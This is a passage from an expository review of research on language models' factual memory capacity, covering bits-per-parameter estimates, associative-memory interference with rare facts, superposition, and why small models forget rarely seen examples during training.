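*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the design of Morris and colleagues with a different family of small models and found a much lower constant, about 0.8 bits per parameter. Total storage still grew roughly linearly with parameter count. Studies therefore agree more on the proportionality than on the constant, and "2 bits per parameter" is best read as the result for well-trained models on simple facts.

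### Real facts from Wikidata

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts, mostly from a commercial table of 10 million companies. They defined a model's capacity as the size of the largest set of facts it could reproduce with at least 95% of them exactly right. Capacity again rose linearly with model size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters (not counting the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token) correctly predicted the capacity of a model with 308 million.

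They then ran the same test on Wikidata. From the resulting line, they estimated that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters, again excluding the embedding table, to memorize all 15 billion of Wikidata's facts in 100 passes through the data. That is about 67 parameters per fact, compared with about 8 for Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies at 100 exposures. Part of the difference is that a Wikidata value can be any of over 100 million entities, which would take about 27 bits to specify, while a made-up university in the biographies is one of 300.

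The estimate is very rough because it extrapolates to a model more than 3,000 times the size of the largest one that Lu and colleagues trained. They concluded that memorizing all public facts was "almost implausible". Models with a trillion parameters now exist, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The 100 passes are a bigger problem, because developers usually go through most of their training text about once, and a rare fact may appear in it only a few times. In the company data, capacity kept rising until about 1,000 passes, and with fewer than about 35 passes the models could hardly memorize anything accurately.

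But that last result can't apply directly to large pre-trained models. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered about a quarter of the questions that had only about ten relevant documents. Some of those answers may have been right by chance, but a large model already trained on the language probably also needs fewer repetitions of a fact than a tiny one trained from scratch.

Lu and colleagues also found that models often store the same information twice. Learning to give a company's registration number from its name, and its name from the number, took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated sets of facts. Facts that a model could have calculated, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes, also took about as much capacity as unrelated facts. Models used less capacity when two attributes of the same company were closely related, such as its type and the code for that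 type. The number of distinct facts that fit therefore depends partly on how many ways the training text states them.

He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, took much larger pretrained models and trained them further on 46 million Wikidata facts. LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters scored 81.64% on a random sample of these facts, measured by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The 7-billion-parameter version scored only slightly lower. They also tested facts about the rarest and most common entities and relations in the data. Both models did worse on the rare ones, and the larger model was not significantly better on either kind.

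Neither model was close to full, so this result doesn't count against a link between size and capacity. The data involves 10.5 million entities, so each fact carries at most about 23 bits and the whole set at most about 1.1 billion, or 0.15 bits per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter model. If storage isn't the limit, doubling it shouldn't help much, and the models more likely missed facts because they had too little training.

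He and colleagues also trained two versions of T5, an older Google model, with about 220 million and 770 million parameters. Storing the whole set could take up to 4.9 bits per parameter in the smaller model and 1.4 in the larger, so capacity could well have been a constraint. Size did help here, especially with rare relations.

### Does capacity grow faster than size?

A more recent result seems to contradict the idea of a fixed number of bits per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrowest transformer (the standard design for language models) that could memorize a set of random facts perfectly. A model's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. Each fact linked a subject to a randomly chosen object through one of three relations, in the form "Paris, capital of, France". The team tuned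 the training settings carefully and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times.

In models with a single layer, the minimum width d grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts N:

d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

A model needed a width of 9 to hold 780 facts and 19 to hold 49,920, so the width about doubled while the number of facts rose 64-fold. Basareh and colleagues call this much better than the linear scaling in earlier work, and suggest that language models may hold far more facts than previously estimated.

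But this comparison leaves out the embedding table, which has one row of d parameters for each token in the vocabulary. Every entity in these experiments is a single token, so adding facts also adds rows. The largest dataset has 16,640 entities, and specifying one takes 14.0 bits, so its 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits.

Outside the table, the model has only 4,617 parameters. If these held all the facts, each would have to store about 152 bits, more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold. The table has 16,643 rows of 19 parameters each, or about 316,000 parameters. Dividing 700,000 bits by all 321,000 parameters gives 2.2 bits per parameter, very close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. Basareh and colleagues report the same calculation for each dataset, and the ratio stays between 2.04 and 2.19 for the six largest.

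Their other experiments are consistent with this. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities and relations. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the table was tiny and the model needed a width of 45. Counting all the parameters gives about 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

At a fixed width of 8, adding layers barely changed how much the model stored per parameter, which was about 2.0 bits with one layer and 1.9 with sixteen. The 16-layer model held only 6.6 times as many facts as the one-layer model, but its total number of parameters, including the table, was also less than 16 times as large.

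The logarithmic result doesn't conflict with linear capacity. The width can grow slowly because the table grows quickly. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can store all of a subject's attributes together in that subject's row of the table and use the rest of the network only to select the attribute the question asks for. Their construction needs a width proportional to the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects. They note that its total parameter count is similar to that of a model that stores the facts elsewhere.

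They also found signs of this arrangement in trained models. They froze the selecting part of a network and replaced the subjects' rows with suitable new ones. The network could then recall an entirely new set of facts without retraining, so the facts must have been in the rows.

Real models have a fixed vocabulary and usually split a name into several tokens, so a new person doesn't add a row to the table. Basareh and colleagues say they did not test whether the logarithmic pattern holds in that case. It couldn't hold indefinitely, because the parameters outside the table would eventually have to store more bits than they can hold.

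Their study shows that poor training can easily make capacity look smaller than it is. When they tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, the minimum width grew roughly as N to the power 0.75, much faster than with full tuning. Measured capacities are therefore lower bounds, since better training might always fit in more. But even 40,000 exposures per fact gave only about 2.2 bits per parameter, so longer training alone probably doesn't explain the higher figure that Morris and colleagues reported.

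### What a ceiling leaves open

A model in everyday use also has to store grammar, writing styles, arithmetic and much else in the same parameters. Lu and colleagues tested the effect of this sharing by training models on facts together with another task, either judging whether one sentence follows from another or classifying product reviews as positive or negative. The models memorized fewer facts than when they trained on facts alone, and did slightly worse on the other task too.

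Guo and Li argue that a model may have far less memory for arbitrary facts than its parameter count suggests. They say that language and reasoning take priority because they improve the model's predictions more, and that common training methods also discourage pure memorization. This is plausible, but nobody has measured what share of a real model's capacity goes to facts. The figure of 42 million people in the earlier example is an upper limit for a model that knows nothing else.

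Even a model's full capacity is tiny compared with its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 the size of that text. When they trained small models on ordinary web text, the models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With larger collections, the models retained less about particular passages and relied more on general patterns.

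A capacity limit also doesn't determine which facts a full model loses. In the main biography experiments, every person appears equally often, so no fact has an advantage. Basareh and colleagues also tried facts whose frequencies followed Zipf's law, and the minimum width grew similarly. But even the rarest fact appeared once in every pass, or up to 40,000 times in total. Uneven frequencies don't seem to reduce capacity when every fact is repeated that often. Ordinary training text repeats rare facts very little, and which ones the model retains depends on how they compete with everything else it is learning.

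## How stored associations interfere with one another

Small models lose rare facts first, possibly because a model adds all its facts together in the same parameters, where each fact interferes with recall of the others. A fact that rarely appeared in training may be too weak to stand out from this interference. Researchers study this idea with a simple associative memory, which retrieves an item, such as a date, when given the item linked to it, such as a name.

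### Many facts in one matrix

A language model represents each name or word by a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. A vector can be pictured as an arrow in d-dimensional space. The overlap of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For arrows of length 1, the overlap is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The memory is a matrix, a square grid of d × d numbers. In the notation of Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, it is

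M = Σ q(i) e_i u_f(i)ᵀ

Here e_i is the vector for the name in fact i, u_f(i) is the vector for its answer, and q(i) is the fact's weight, or how strongly the memory holds it. The outer product e_i u_f(i)ᵀ is a grid of every entry in the first vector multiplied by every entry in the second. M is the sum of these grids, so each fact is spread across the whole matrix and shares its entries with other facts.

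To look up a name, multiply its vector e_i by the matrix and choose the answer whose vector overlaps most with the result. A candidate answer y gets the score

score(y) = Σ q(j) (e_i · e_j) (u_f(j) · u_y)

where the sum runs over all stored facts j, and the dots stand for overlaps. For the right answer, fact i itself contributes exactly q(i), which is the signal. Everything else is noise from other facts. The noise would vanish if all the names' vectors were at right angles, but d dimensions have room for only d such vectors. A memory with more names than dimensions has to let some of them overlap.

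### Three facts in two dimensions

Suppose a memory of width 2 stores the opening years of three fictional bridges and weights each fact by how often the training text mentions it.

| Bridge | Name vector | Year | Year vector | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | (1, 0) | 1932 | (1, 0) | 10 |
| Regional | (0, 1) | 1964 | (0, 1) | 3 |
| Footbridge | (0.8, 0.6) | 1987 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |

The footbridge's name overlaps with the famous bridge's by 0.8 and with the regional bridge's by 0.6. Looking up the footbridge therefore gives

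10 × 0.8 × (1, 0) + 3 × 0.6 × (0, 1) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (8.6, 2.6)

This result has an overlap of 8.6 with the vector for 1932, 2.6 with the vector for 1964, and 0.6 × 8.6 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 7.24 with the vector for 1987. The overlap with 1932 is the largest, so the memory returns 1932, the famous bridge's year. It still returns the right years for the other two bridges.

If all three weights were 1, the memory would return the correct year for every bridge, so the error comes from the unequal weights. Raising the footbridge's weight above 4.4 would also fix the error. But above 5, the memory would return the footbridge's year for the regional bridge, so strengthening one fact can make the memory recall another incorrectly.

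Equal weights don't always prevent interference, though. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) illustrates a two-dimensional case in which three equally weighted facts interfere with one another because of the directions in which their vectors happen to point.

### Why a wider model has less noise

In a wide model, two vectors rarely overlap by as much as 0.8 unless something has pushed them together. Two random vectors of length 1 with d entries typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.1 at a width of 100, 0.03 at 1,024 and 0.016 at 4,096. We can rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, and the overlap is then the other vector's first entry. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and a typical entry is about 1/√d in size.

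A space can hold many more vectors if they are allowed to overlap slightly. Cabannes and colleagues prove a bound implying that a million vectors can fit into 4,096 dimensions with no two overlapping by more than about 0.12.

Whether a memory recalls a fact depends on how its signal compares with the total noise. Take questions with only a few possible answers, such as which continent a place is in. Each fact with a given wrong answer adds its weight times roughly 1/√d to that answer's score, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively. Random contributions of this kind partly cancel, and their total size is about √(Q/d), where Q is the sum of the squared weights of the facts that share the answer. The memory recalls fact i roughly when

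q(i) > √(Q/d)

Cabannes and colleagues prove bounds on the error that have this form, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

If the weights equal the facts' frequencies, which follow Zipf's law with exponent α, then q(i) is proportional to 1/i^α. The few most common facts then make up most of Q, which stays about the same however long the tail is. The condition becomes 1/i^α > c/√d for some constant c, so the memory recalls facts only down to a rank of about d^(1/(2α)). A wider memory has a lower noise floor, so it recalls rarer facts. Smith and colleagues use a version of this argument to motivate the curve they fitted to 16 models.

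### The scaling law and its two terms

Cabannes and colleagues combine the limit from width with a limit from data. If T is the number of training examples, the error follows

error ≈ T^−(1−1/α) + d^−c

The first term is the share of questions about facts that never appeared in training. A fact of rank i appears about T/i^α times, so the missing facts are those beyond a rank of about T^(1/α). Extra width can't reduce this term. The second term covers facts that appeared in training but that the memory can't recall, and its exponent c depends on how the memory weights its facts. The last column uses α = 1.24.

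| Weights | Facts recalled | c | Fall in the second term with ten times the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| By frequency | about d^(1/(2α)) | (α−1)/(2α) | 20% |
| Equal for roughly the d commonest facts, zero for the rest | about d | α−1 | 42% |

Weighting facts by frequency uses width inefficiently, because the most common facts are stored far more strongly than they need to be and interfere with rarer ones. Cabannes and colleagues prove that the second method is essentially the best possible for random vectors. It works only because it leaves out the rarest facts. In a simulation with 100 facts and α = 2, giving every fact equal weight produced a high error at widths below 100, because the noise was too strong for common and rare facts alike. Once the width passed 100, the error quickly fell towards zero.

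Dohmatob and colleagues add a third error term for training text that lacks the rarest facts. Text generated by another model, for example, may contain only the k most common facts. The extra error is about k^−(α−1), and neither a wider model nor more of the same text reduces it.

### How much of the tail a larger model recovers

The errors in these laws are weighted by how often questions come up, whereas tail coverage counts every fact once.

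Suppose a model stores the k most common facts perfectly and nothing else, and people ask about each fact in proportion to how often text mentions it. With Zipf exponent α, the share of questions it misses is proportional to k^−(α−1). Smith and colleagues obtained an exponent of 1.24 for scholarly concepts with a second estimation method, and they cite work that found about the same value for the units of skill that a Pythia model learns. With an exponent of 1.24, storing ten times as many facts multiplies the missed share by 10^−0.24, or 0.58, which cuts it by about 42%. The table assumes that questions draw on an endless list of facts, except in the last column, which considers only the billion most common facts.

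| Facts stored | Questions missed | Missed facts among the commonest billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 99.999% |
| 100,000 | 5.5% | 99.99% |
| 1 million | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 1.8% | 99% |
| 100 million | 1.1% | 90% |

A model that stored 1 million facts would answer almost 97% of the questions, though it would contain only one fact in a thousand. Storing 10 million would reduce the share of missed questions by only 1.4 percentage points, but it would cover ten times as many rare facts.

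Progress on typical questions is also slow. A model must store about 18 times as many facts to halve the share of questions it misses, and about 15,000 times as many to cut that share by a factor of ten. These figures are sensitive to the exponent, for which Smith and colleagues' main estimate is 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.30). Across that interval, storing ten times as many facts cuts the share of missed questions by between 34% and 50%.

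If the facts are arbitrary, better engineering can't speed up this slow improvement. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove that if a model has B bits for storing random answers, its average loss can fall no faster than B^−(α−1), the same exponent as in the calculation above. The best such a model can do is store the most common facts that fit.

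### From d facts to d²

A matrix of width d has d² parameters, so a memory that holds only about d facts uses them inefficiently. At a width of 1,000, it would use about 1,000 parameters per fact. A limit of about d facts would also conflict with the experiments on small models, in which capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

The low figure comes from assuming that many facts share a few answers, so one fact disturbs another by about 1/√d whenever the vectors for their names overlap. If every fact has its own answer, one fact disturbs another only if the vectors for their answers overlap too, which shrinks most disturbances to 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d. With N equally weighted facts, the noise is about √N/d, which stays below the signal of 1 until N approaches d².

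Not quite all of d² is available, because the right answer has to beat the strongest of N − 1 competitors, and the strongest of many random scores is well above a typical one. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, prove that for large random problems, the limit is

d² = 2N ln N

This is the smallest width at which some matrix can recall every fact. The plain sum of outer products recalls every fact once d² exceeds 8N ln N. For a width of 1,000, the formulas give about 47,000 facts for the best matrix and 13,000 for the plain sum.

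Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) explain this difference in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*. In the plain sum, the right answers' scores vary widely, so some are far higher than necessary while others fall below those of competing answers. The best matrix gives nearly all the right answers scores just above what they need. The formulas describe very wide matrices, and the networks in the paper's experiments stored somewhat more than the theory predicted.

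This limit is about N log₂ N / d² = 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits per parameter in trained models, which is the same order of magnitude even though the calculation allows only one matrix and fixed random vectors.

A training procedure may not find this best matrix quickly. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, study facts whose frequencies follow a power law. One very large update with plain gradient descent stores about the d^(1/(2α)) most common facts, the same number as weighting by frequency. One update with Muon, a newer training method that evens out the strengths of different directions in the update, stores about d^(1+1/(2α)). With α = 1.24 and a width of 1,000, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, gradient descent stores 16 facts and Muon stores 16,000. In a simplified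 analysis of repeated updates, the number of facts stored eventually approaches d² with both methods. How many rare facts a matrix stores therefore depends on the training method and how long training runs, as well as on width.

### Building the memory into a transformer

A single matrix is much simpler than a language model, which has to work out what a question asks before it can retrieve an answer. Nichani and colleagues studied a task that requires both steps. Each input contains a subject, such as France, and a relation, such as capital, among irrelevant tokens, and the model must output the answer, in this case Paris.

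A one-layer transformer can be built to recall facts perfectly in at least two ways. Both use attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, to pick out the subject, such as "France", and the relation, such as "capital". In the first design, attention also stores the facts. It turns "France" into the sum of the vectors for every answer about France, and "capital" into the sum of the vectors for every capital. Paris is the only answer in both sums, so it gets the highest score. In the second design, attention passes the combined vector for "France" and "capital" to an MLP, the other main part of a transformer layer, which stores the answer for each combination. In both designs, the number of facts the model can hold is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in the part that stores them.

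These designs prove only that suitable parameters exist, so Nichani and colleagues also trained models of many shapes and sizes. For each model, they searched for the largest set of random facts it could learn with at least 99% accuracy. The size of this set grew linearly with the total number of parameters. On a fixed set of 1,024 facts, models could make up for a smaller MLP with more attention parameters, or the reverse, as long as they had enough attention parameters to find the subject and relation.

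Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, give further evidence that attention can store associations by itself. They trained one-layer models with no MLP to memorize which token follows each pair of tokens. Accuracy rose linearly with the number of attention heads (units that work in parallel) and faster than the minimum rate they had proved.

Nichani and colleagues also found an intermediate stage in training, which they call a hallucination stage, when the model had learned the relation but not the subject. Asked for the capital of France, it would name a more or less random country's capital. This stage ended with further training in their experiments, where the model saw every fact often enough to learn it.

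### Overlapping directions in real models

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' vectors overlap. A feature can be a token, a concept or some other property of the input. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Yizhou Liu et al., 2025) provides the best evidence for superposition here.

They began with a small network that compressed many features into a few dimensions, d, and then reconstructed them. With weak superposition, the network gave separate directions to the most common features and dropped the others. Its loss matched the total frequency of the dropped features, which falls as d^−(α−1) when frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent α. The best version of the law from Cabannes and colleagues has the same exponent. With strong superposition, the network represented all the features in overlapping directions.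 The loss then came mainly from the squared overlaps and fell as about 1/d for a wide range of frequency distributions.

Liu and colleagues then examined the output heads of models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The output head is the matrix that turns a model's final vector into a score for each possible next token. It contains a vector for each of over 50,000 tokens, but each vector has at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between these vectors was roughly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. The part of the models' loss that depends on size fell in proportion to d to the power −0.91 (±0.04), close to the predicted −1.

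This is good evidence that real models store tokens in overlapping directions, but much weaker evidence about facts. With so many more tokens than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, and random vectors would also have an average squared overlap of 1/d. The loss covers all of language, of which rare facts are a tiny part. Liu and colleagues point out that some of the loss must come from the layers that process the text, which their small network leaves out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, accepts the measurements as support for one interpretation of the output head, but not as proof of what drives the loss throughout the network.

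### How well the account holds up

The associative account explains why small models retain common facts, why larger models recall rarer facts, and why a failed lookup can return the answer to a different fact. It is less clear whether trained language models meet the account's assumptions.

Most of the proofs use random vectors, but models learn theirs, which can change the result substantially. Cabannes and colleagues trained the vectors along with the memory and stored 100 facts with five possible answers in two dimensions. Random vectors would have needed about 100 dimensions. Training could move each name's vector close to the vector for its answer. There is less freedom to do this in a real model, which uses the same name in many facts, but training probably still arranges the names' vectors to reduce harmful overlaps. It may also give similar things similar vectors, which would concentrate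 the interference among them.

Nobody has measured how a fact's signal grows with its frequency in a real model. Smith and colleagues assume that the signal is a power of frequency, that the number of dimensions available for facts is a power of parameter count, and that a fact's frequency is a power of the number of works on its topic. They acknowledge that they can estimate only combinations of these exponents from their data, so they can't check the three assumptions separately. They also chose the S-shaped curve partly because it keeps scores between 0 and 1, and they say their data are consistent with it but don't rule out other curves.

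The account is hard to refute because its exponents can be chosen freely. If the signal is proportional to frequency and only width lowers the noise, a tenfold increase in parameters should lower the frequency a fact needs for recall by about 37%. If the available dimensions instead grow in proportion to all the parameters, that frequency should fall by 68%. Smith and colleagues found that the median citation count of correctly recalled works fell by more than half, which is between the two predictions. The median is only a rough guide to the cutoff, but other exponents could have fit almost any figure.

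Mechanisms other than interference would produce similar data. A model that kept each fact in its own slot, and filled the slots with the most common facts first, would have no interference. Larger versions of it would still recall rarer facts, and the share of missed questions would follow the same power law. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) makes the general point that similar power laws can come from different statistical or computational limits.

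Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with many narrow layers stored about as much per parameter as models with a few wide ones. This counts against the simplest version of the interference account, in which width alone sets the noise floor. Interference can still explain the result if deep models spread their facts over many matrices, as the designs of Nichani and colleagues suggest they could. But Nichani and colleagues leave open whether large language models use similar memories, and whether researchers could locate particular facts in them.

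A more direct test would look at which wrong answers a model gives. If interference causes the errors, a model that forgets a fact should tend to give the answer for a more common fact whose name has a similar vector, as when it gave the famous bridge's year for the footbridge. There would be no reason to expect that pattern if facts were stored in separate slots. Researchers could also change the overlap between names while keeping the number of parameters fixed, and see whether recall changes by the predicted amount.

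## Why small models forget rare examples during training

A small model can fail to learn a fact even when it has the capacity to store it and the fact appears thousands of times in training. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained a model with 70 million parameters on web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 imaginary people. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold about 140 million bits. The biographies contain only about 15 million, if their attributes carry as much information as Allen-Zhu and Li's. But when biographies made up 20% of the text, the model recalled almost none of them even after 512 billion tokens, although each had appeared about 3,000 times.

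In shorter runs, the same model began to learn the biographies once their share passed 30%. The model could therefore store them, but at the lower share, training used its parameters for other things. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far of how this happens.

### What more data can't fix

Perhaps a small model just learns more slowly and would catch up with enough text. Huang and colleagues argue against this using a standard formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

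L = L₀ + A / N^a + B / D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. More data shrinks only the last term, so even with unlimited data a small model keeps the loss A / N^a. In one well-known fit, a is about 0.46, which makes this term nearly three times as large for a model a tenth of the size. A large model with enough data can therefore reach a lower loss than the small one ever can.

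Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not hold with unlimited data, so they treat this argument only as motivation. The argument also doesn't show which parts of the data the small model fails to learn, so they used a much simpler network to study that.

### Which features a model keeps

The simple network learns 32 tasks at once. Its input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and each task requires certain combinations of them, which the paper calls features. Before it can answer, the network has to compress the input into N numbers, where N is the network's width, so it can keep only N features.

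Some tasks come up more often than others, and within a task, some features matter more to the answer. Huang and colleagues define a feature's utility as

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

The best network of width N provably keeps the N features with the highest utility. Its remaining loss is the sum of the utilities of the features it drops.

Suppose the common tasks have five features, with utilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01, and a rare task has one feature with a utility of 0.02.

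| Width | Features the best network keeps | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.08, 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.08, 0.03, **0.02 (rare)** | 0.01 |
| 6 | all six | 0 |

The rare feature's critical width is 5, the smallest width at which the network keeps it. At a width of 4, the network would have to drop the common feature worth 0.03 to represent the rare one, which would raise the loss by 0.01. If a few rare examples did push the network toward this swap, later training would undo it. At a width of 5, the network keeps the rare feature because it is worth more than the common feature it displaces, which is worth only 0.01.

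In general, the critical width is the smallest N at which the Nth common feature is worth no more than the rare one. A network below that width could represent the rare feature in place of a common one, but its predictions would be worse on average.

What a network learns depends on how strong a task's features are as well as how common the task is. A strong feature of a rare task can have a higher utility than a weak feature of a common one, and when Huang and colleagues varied the complexity of the tasks, the networks sometimes learned features of rarer tasks first. In the simplest version of the experiment, each task had one feature, and all the features were equally strong, so the network should have needed a width of k to learn the kth most common task. The measured widths matched this almost exactly.

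The main runs lasted 100,000 training steps. Huang and colleagues extended some to a million, but the models still didn't improve on the tasks they had failed to learn.

### The update-and-forget cycle

The utility rule describes where training ends up. To explain how it gets there, Huang and colleagues look at the individual updates. Training adjusts the parameters after each batch of examples, and the gradient gives the direction and size of the adjustment.

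Common tasks pull on the parameters only as long as the network still has something to learn about them. The paper proves that the size of their combined gradient is at most

2 √(μ × δ)

where μ is the highest utility among the common features and δ is the total utility of the common features that the network hasn't yet captured. In the example above, a network of width 2 leaves at least 0.12 of the common utility uncaptured, which puts the limit at 0.49. At a width of 4, that amount can fall to 0.01 and the limit to 0.14. A wider network can therefore reach a state in which common examples barely disturb it, and whatever it learns from a rare example is more likely to last.

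The paper illustrates the opposite case with a single neuron shared by two unrelated tasks. A rare example turns the neuron slightly towards the rare task, and each common example then turns it back. Each common example multiplies what remains of the turn by about 1 − 2η, where η is the size of a training step. With η = 0.01, about 82% of the turn remains after 10 common examples, 13% after 100, and almost nothing after 500. In a simulation with two neurons, each neuron specialized in one task, and the network retained the rare task.

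A small network learns a little from a rare example, forgets it while training on the common examples that follow, and starts again from almost nothing when the next rare example appears. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop.

To test this, they kept the rare task's total frequency fixed and changed only the spacing of its examples. They withheld the task for between 64 and 1,280 steps, then put all the missed examples into one batch. The rare task made up about 0.06% of the examples and each batch held 512, so the network received about 20 rare examples at once after the shortest gap and about 400 after the longest.

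Networks of every width learned less about the rare task when there were longer gaps between injections of its examples, but the effect was much stronger in narrow networks. A narrow network briefly picked up the task after each injection, then lost nearly all of it before the next. Wide networks kept more of what they had learned and built on it.

Some of the damage from long gaps may have come from a cap on the size of each training update. With the cap, 400 examples in a single batch may have moved the parameters less than the same examples spread over many batches. But the cap wouldn't explain why the narrow networks lost the signal again between injections, and those measurements are the best evidence for forgetting.

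Forgetting also depends on model size when developers add new material after pre-training. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained it further on Spanish. It could improve in Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same kind with much less pre-training still had spare capacity and could learn Spanish without getting much worse at English. Among models that started with the same pre-training loss, larger ones forgot less.

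Marek and colleagues also reduced forgetting by mixing in text that the model had generated before the new training and penalizing changes in its predictions on that text. This reduced forgetting more than using a larger model did, although it couldn't prevent it in models that were nearly at capacity. How much a model forgets therefore depends on more than its size.

### Two invented tasks in real language models

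Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in ordinary pre-training. They trained five models with the OLMo architecture on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, a public collection of text. The models, named 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B, actually have 7.0 million, 29 million, 371 million, 1.28 billion and 4.7 billion parameters, respectively.

They inserted into this text examples of two tasks that would almost never occur naturally. They picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by one of two label words, which indicates whether the first token's value is smaller. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means that it is. In the modular addition task, the third token is the one whose value equals the sum of the first two tokens' values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more.

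Each task has 10,000 possible examples. The researchers trained the models on half of the examples and tested them on the other half, so a model could do well on the test only by working out the hidden values and the rule. The frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or roughly from 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches.

Only the larger models learned the tasks at low frequencies. On the comparison task, the effect of size depended strongly on how rare the examples were. With 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of all sizes did about equally well at a given level of general language ability. With one example per batch, the smaller models stalled one by one while the larger models kept improving. At 210 billion tokens, the 20M model has seen about 7,300 tokens per parameter, so its failure is unlikely to be due to too little training.

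The spacing experiment gave a similar result. The researchers inserted one example in every batch, ten in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth batch. The total number of examples was always the same, but the models did worse on the task when the gaps were long.

Huang and colleagues looked for interference directly by measuring gradients in the neurons that mattered most for the comparison task. They computed the direction in which these neurons would have to change to improve performance on the task, then compared it with the actual updates using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1.

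| Model | Similarity of the whole update to the task direction when the task appears | Similarity of the update from ordinary text alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20M | swings widely from batch to batch | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300M | 0.04 ± 0.04 | close to 0 |
| 1B | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

In the 1B model, ordinary text hardly moved the neurons along the task direction, so the small push from the inserted examples stood out. In the 20M model, ordinary text moved them by large and variable amounts, which masked the task's signal. Directions, like stored vectors, overlap more by chance when there are fewer dimensions, so size alone should explain some of this difference.

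These figures are better evidence of noise than of erasure. Taken literally, a positive average of 0.10 means that ordinary text pushed the 20M model towards the task more often than away from it. Huang and colleagues attribute this to random collisions. Stronger evidence of forgetting is that larger models retained more of the task when it appeared only once every 100 batches.

### Larger models also memorize in fewer repetitions

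If a larger model needs fewer repetitions to memorize an example, it will also memorize rarer ones. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that earlier research has consistently found that larger models need fewer repetitions to memorize training text in general. One possible reason is that larger models have learned more about language, so they predict a new sentence better and have less of it to memorize.

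Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) removed this advantage in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* by training models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each. The sequences' frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent of 1. A sequence counted as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. Larger models still memorized sequences of a given frequency rank after fewer presentations.

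The models also got better at memorizing as training went on, which Nguyen and colleagues call meta-memorization. In the 12-layer models, a sequence ten times rarer than another needed only about a fifth as many presentations. It still took about twice as long to learn, because it appeared a tenth as often.

In one experiment, researchers replaced all the sequences with new ones partway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after seeing them once. But by the end of training, models had forgotten the original sequences, so memorizing a sequence quickly doesn't guarantee that a model will retain it.

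Nguyen and colleagues suggest that attention gradually learns a general way of identifying sequences, while the MLP stores specific sequences. To test this, they trained a model on one set of sequences, then on a new set, and then restored its MLP from the first stage. The model did better than chance on the original sequences, even though its attention had continued to change. In their account, larger models memorize faster because their attention can pass more information to the MLP.

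Faster memorization may be a separate advantage from better retention, or partly the same one. The formula used to estimate memorization speed doesn't account for forgetting between presentations, so a model that learned no more from each presentation but forgot less afterward would also appear to memorize faster.

### From rules to facts

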